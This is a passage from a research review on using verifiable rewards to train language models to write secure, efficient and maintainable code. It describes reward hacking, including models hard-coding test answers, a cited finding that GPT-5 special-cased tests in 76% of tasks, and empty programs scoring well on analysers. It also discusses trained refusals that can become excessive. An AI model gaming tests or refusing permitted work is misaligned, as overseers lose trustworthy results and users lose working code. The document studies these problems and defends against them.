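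On each of these tasks, the model then does better to refuse unless it has more than an 80% chance of writing secure code. To discourage needless refusals, the researchers also trained the model on ordinary coding problems and harmless questions about security. This seems to have worked, since the share of harmless coding requests that a 14-billion-parameter model answered with secure code rose from 84% to 97%.

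It is less clear that the model got better at writing secure code that works. On CodeLMSec, where a different analyser looks for flaws, its score rose from 40% to 98%. On the Python part of CWEval, where code must both work and be secure, its score rose only from 48% to 52%. The CWEval scores in this comparison are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that there were about 25 tasks and the model gained one. SafeCoder, an older fine-tuning method tested on the same model, scored 98% on CodeLMSec but only 20% on CWEval. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect analyser score while becoming much worse at writing code that both works and is secure.

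Analyser-only rewards don't always lead to trivial code. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which repeatedly refine a whole program instead of writing it from left to right. One of these models, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of HumanEval problems after training on scores from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style, compared with 53.9% after training on unit tests.

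Unit tests measured both results, so the gain isn't just a better Pylint score. But training with a reward that checked only whether the response contained extractable code reached 65.2%, about three fewer of the 164 problems, so Pylint's checks may have mattered little. The test reward stayed near zero for much of training, so the model could learn very little from it. A second model, Dream-Coder, benefited less from Pylint.

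### What a correctness gate leaves in

Suppose a reward gives half a point for passing the tests and half a point for a clean analysis. An empty program fails the tests but has a clean analysis, so it scores 0.5. On a hard problem, a real attempt might pass the tests 30% of the time and be clean 60% of the time, for an average of 0.45, so training favors the empty program. A correctness gate gives no reward unless the program passes the tests. The empty program then scores 0, and any attempt with some chance of passing does better on average.

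The stored-answers program from the time-conversion example would still earn the full reward. It passes all three tests, has no branches and calls nothing unsafe. It is also one line shorter than the clean version, so a reward for brevity would favor it. The gate uses the same three tests as before, so it has the same gaps.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, also points out that a correctness term doesn't prevent this kind of program. It describes a benchmark built to detect code that special-cases tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. In another study it cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of the code revisions that had satisfied the analyser CodeQL.

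### The cost of a usable measure

Even running time, which has an obvious measure, is hard to turn into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) started with problems from programming contests. The original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so small delays in the computer could decide which program looked faster. When the researchers reran unchanged code on the machines used for training, its rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points.

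They generated about 350,000 larger tests for speed and 430,000 more for correctness, and timed the programs on separate machines. Only 1,302 of the 12,275 original problems had a wide enough spread of running times to be useful. Even with these improvements, simply rewarding shorter times lowered the rate of correct programs by 2–4%.

More carefully designed rewards worked better. One 32-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote programs that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution 50% of the time, compared with 31% after ordinary RLVR. Its overall correctness stayed about the same.

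Average results can improve even as very poor results become more common. Chambon and colleagues describe an earlier system, Afterburner, that added together rewards for correctness and speed. It made programs more efficient overall, but the share slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

### Would sampling do as well?

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to filter outputs without training. The developer asks the model for n programs, discards any that fail the available tests, and keeps the one that scores best on some measure of quality. If 30% of programs are clean, a sample of four has a 76% chance of including at least one.

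This makes best-of-n a useful baseline. Suppose a technique has the model write, criticize and revise a program over four calls, and 60% of the results are clean. That is twice the rate of a single call, but lower than the rate from picking the best of four attempts, if the developer can recognize a clean program. Comparing techniques at equal computation helps separate the technique's benefit from that of extra attempts.

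Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques meant to make generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 of them (11%) measured any of these qualities beyond the one they targeted, including 15 of the 124 that trained the model. Most studies (84%) measured correctness, but of the results that reported a gain in the targeted quality, about a quarter showed correctness unchanged, mixed or worse, and another 29% didn't report correctness. So for most techniques, we don't know whether improving one quality harmed others.

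Kadam also tested 66 of these techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Compared with a single call, 51 improved the average score on every measure of their target. But only one beat best-of-n on its primary measure by more than the 95% margin of error, while 22 did worse and the other 43 were within that margin. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins.

The results also depended on the measure. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of the 29 techniques aimed at security triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only six produced more code that both worked and was secure.

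The comparison puts training methods at a disadvantage because best-of-n used an average of 4.2 calls per task, while eight of the ten training methods used one. A developer who will run a model millions of times may reasonably prefer training it once to making extra calls on every task. When Kadam compared the training methods with best-of-two, three of the ten had better average scores on every target measure. None did against the four-call version.

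### Reinforcement learning with a second check

A more detailed experiment in the same paper tested RLVR with a gated reward. Kadam trained two Gemma models with GRPO and rewarded a program only if it passed its tests and the analysers found nothing wrong. The table compares the trained models with the originals, using best-of-four sampling for both.

| Measure | Gemma 4 31B: original → trained | Gemma 4 26B: original → trained |
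|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Programs with a security warning | 35.6% → 27.7% | 38.3% → 28.9% |
| Works and is secure, CWEval | 55.4% → 56.2% | 50.4% → 53.2% |
| Works and is secure, BaxBench | 40.1% → 38.2% | 37.1% → 38.5% |
| Readability and maintainability, rated 1–5 by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |

The warnings, which closely match what the reward measured, fell by about a quarter to a third. The reward did not include the other three measures, and of these only the smaller model's rating clearly improved. The margins of error on the two security benchmarks are about 4 to 8 points, so modest gains are possible. Human raters also found no clear difference.

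The trained 31B model also scored 5.7 points lower on HumanEval+, an old benchmark that it may have seen during pretraining. It showed no clear loss on new contest problems. Unlike an analyser-only reward, the gated reward at least didn't lead to a collapse in correctness.

Simply asking for better code did worse. In a single call, an instruction to write high-quality code increased maintainability warnings in all four main models that Kadam tested. Orlanski and colleagues, however, saw an improvement from prompting on SlopCodeBench, perhaps because their prompt listed specific kinds of bloated code to avoid and they measured structure over many stages of work.

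Kadam's results warrant some caution. The paper is a single-author preprint funded by Kadam's employer, and the other human raters were Kadam's colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies, extracted their results and rated code, and was also one of the models tested. A second person who checked a sample agreed with 91% of its initial screening decisions, but with only 79% of its judgments about whether a technique had helped or harmed.

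Most of the 66 techniques are prompts, repair loops and other methods that don't change the model's parameters. The original selection rule picked no reinforcement learning methods for the training group, so Kadam swapped in three, including PurpCode. One win in 66 is therefore a good reason to demand a sampling baseline, but only weak evidence about rewards in RLVR.

### Reasoning, abstention and proofs

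Researchers have tried similar remedies outside code. An improvement is more convincing if they judge it by something the reward didn't measure.

| Remedy | What the reward measured | What judged success | Independent of the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics for mathematical reasoning | Scores from a small model trained to imitate Gemini | Gemini, with a check against human experts | Partly |
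| Rewards for reasoning that affects or supports the answer | CIR or SR | The same two measures, and a stricter version of SR | Mostly not |
| A prover trained against a small verifier | Correctness and the verifier's rating | People judging whether solutions were correct | Yes |
| Unanswerable problems in the training mix | Saying "I don't know" to them | Refusals on new unanswerable questions | No, though the questions were new |
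| Proof shortening | Share of the proof removed | Length, and the time Lean took to check the proof | Partly, but neither measures readability |

The prover experiment gives the clearest evidence of a real improvement because people did the judging. The refusal results are harder to interpret. The results on new questions show that the model didn't just memorize which training problems to refuse, but they don't rule out the excessive refusal described earlier.

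### Properties without a cheap measure

No program can reliably tell whether a change fits a project's design, or whether a proof helps a reader understand a theorem. A language model could judge both, but the evidence on its reliability is mixed. Kadam cites a benchmark where language models' readability ratings for Python code had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's. In Kadam's own experiment, Claude Opus 5.5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average of two human raters. A newer model and a detailed rating scale may explain some of the difference. Even if a judge's ratings match people's at first, they may stop matching once a model trains on them.

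People can't read every training output, but they can read a random sample from each of a few checkpoints. Suppose reviewers reject 30% of passing programs before training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, they need to read about 350 programs from each checkpoint. At ten minutes per program, comparing two checkpoints takes nearly 120 hours. Detecting a rise to 50% takes only about 90 programs from each.

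It helps to keep the reviewers' verdicts out of the reward. If a developer trains a model to predict those verdicts and then rewards high predictions, the predictions become another measure that training can exploit. Choosing the checkpoint with the best review score also introduces some bias, because part of its lead may be luck. Reviewers should therefore confirm the choice on a fresh sample.

Reviewers can also test the automated measures by reading programs written for the same problems, some that passed the analyser early in training and some that passed later, without knowing which are which. If they reject more of the later programs, passing the analyser has become a worse guide to quality, and the developer should fix the analyser or remove it from the reward.
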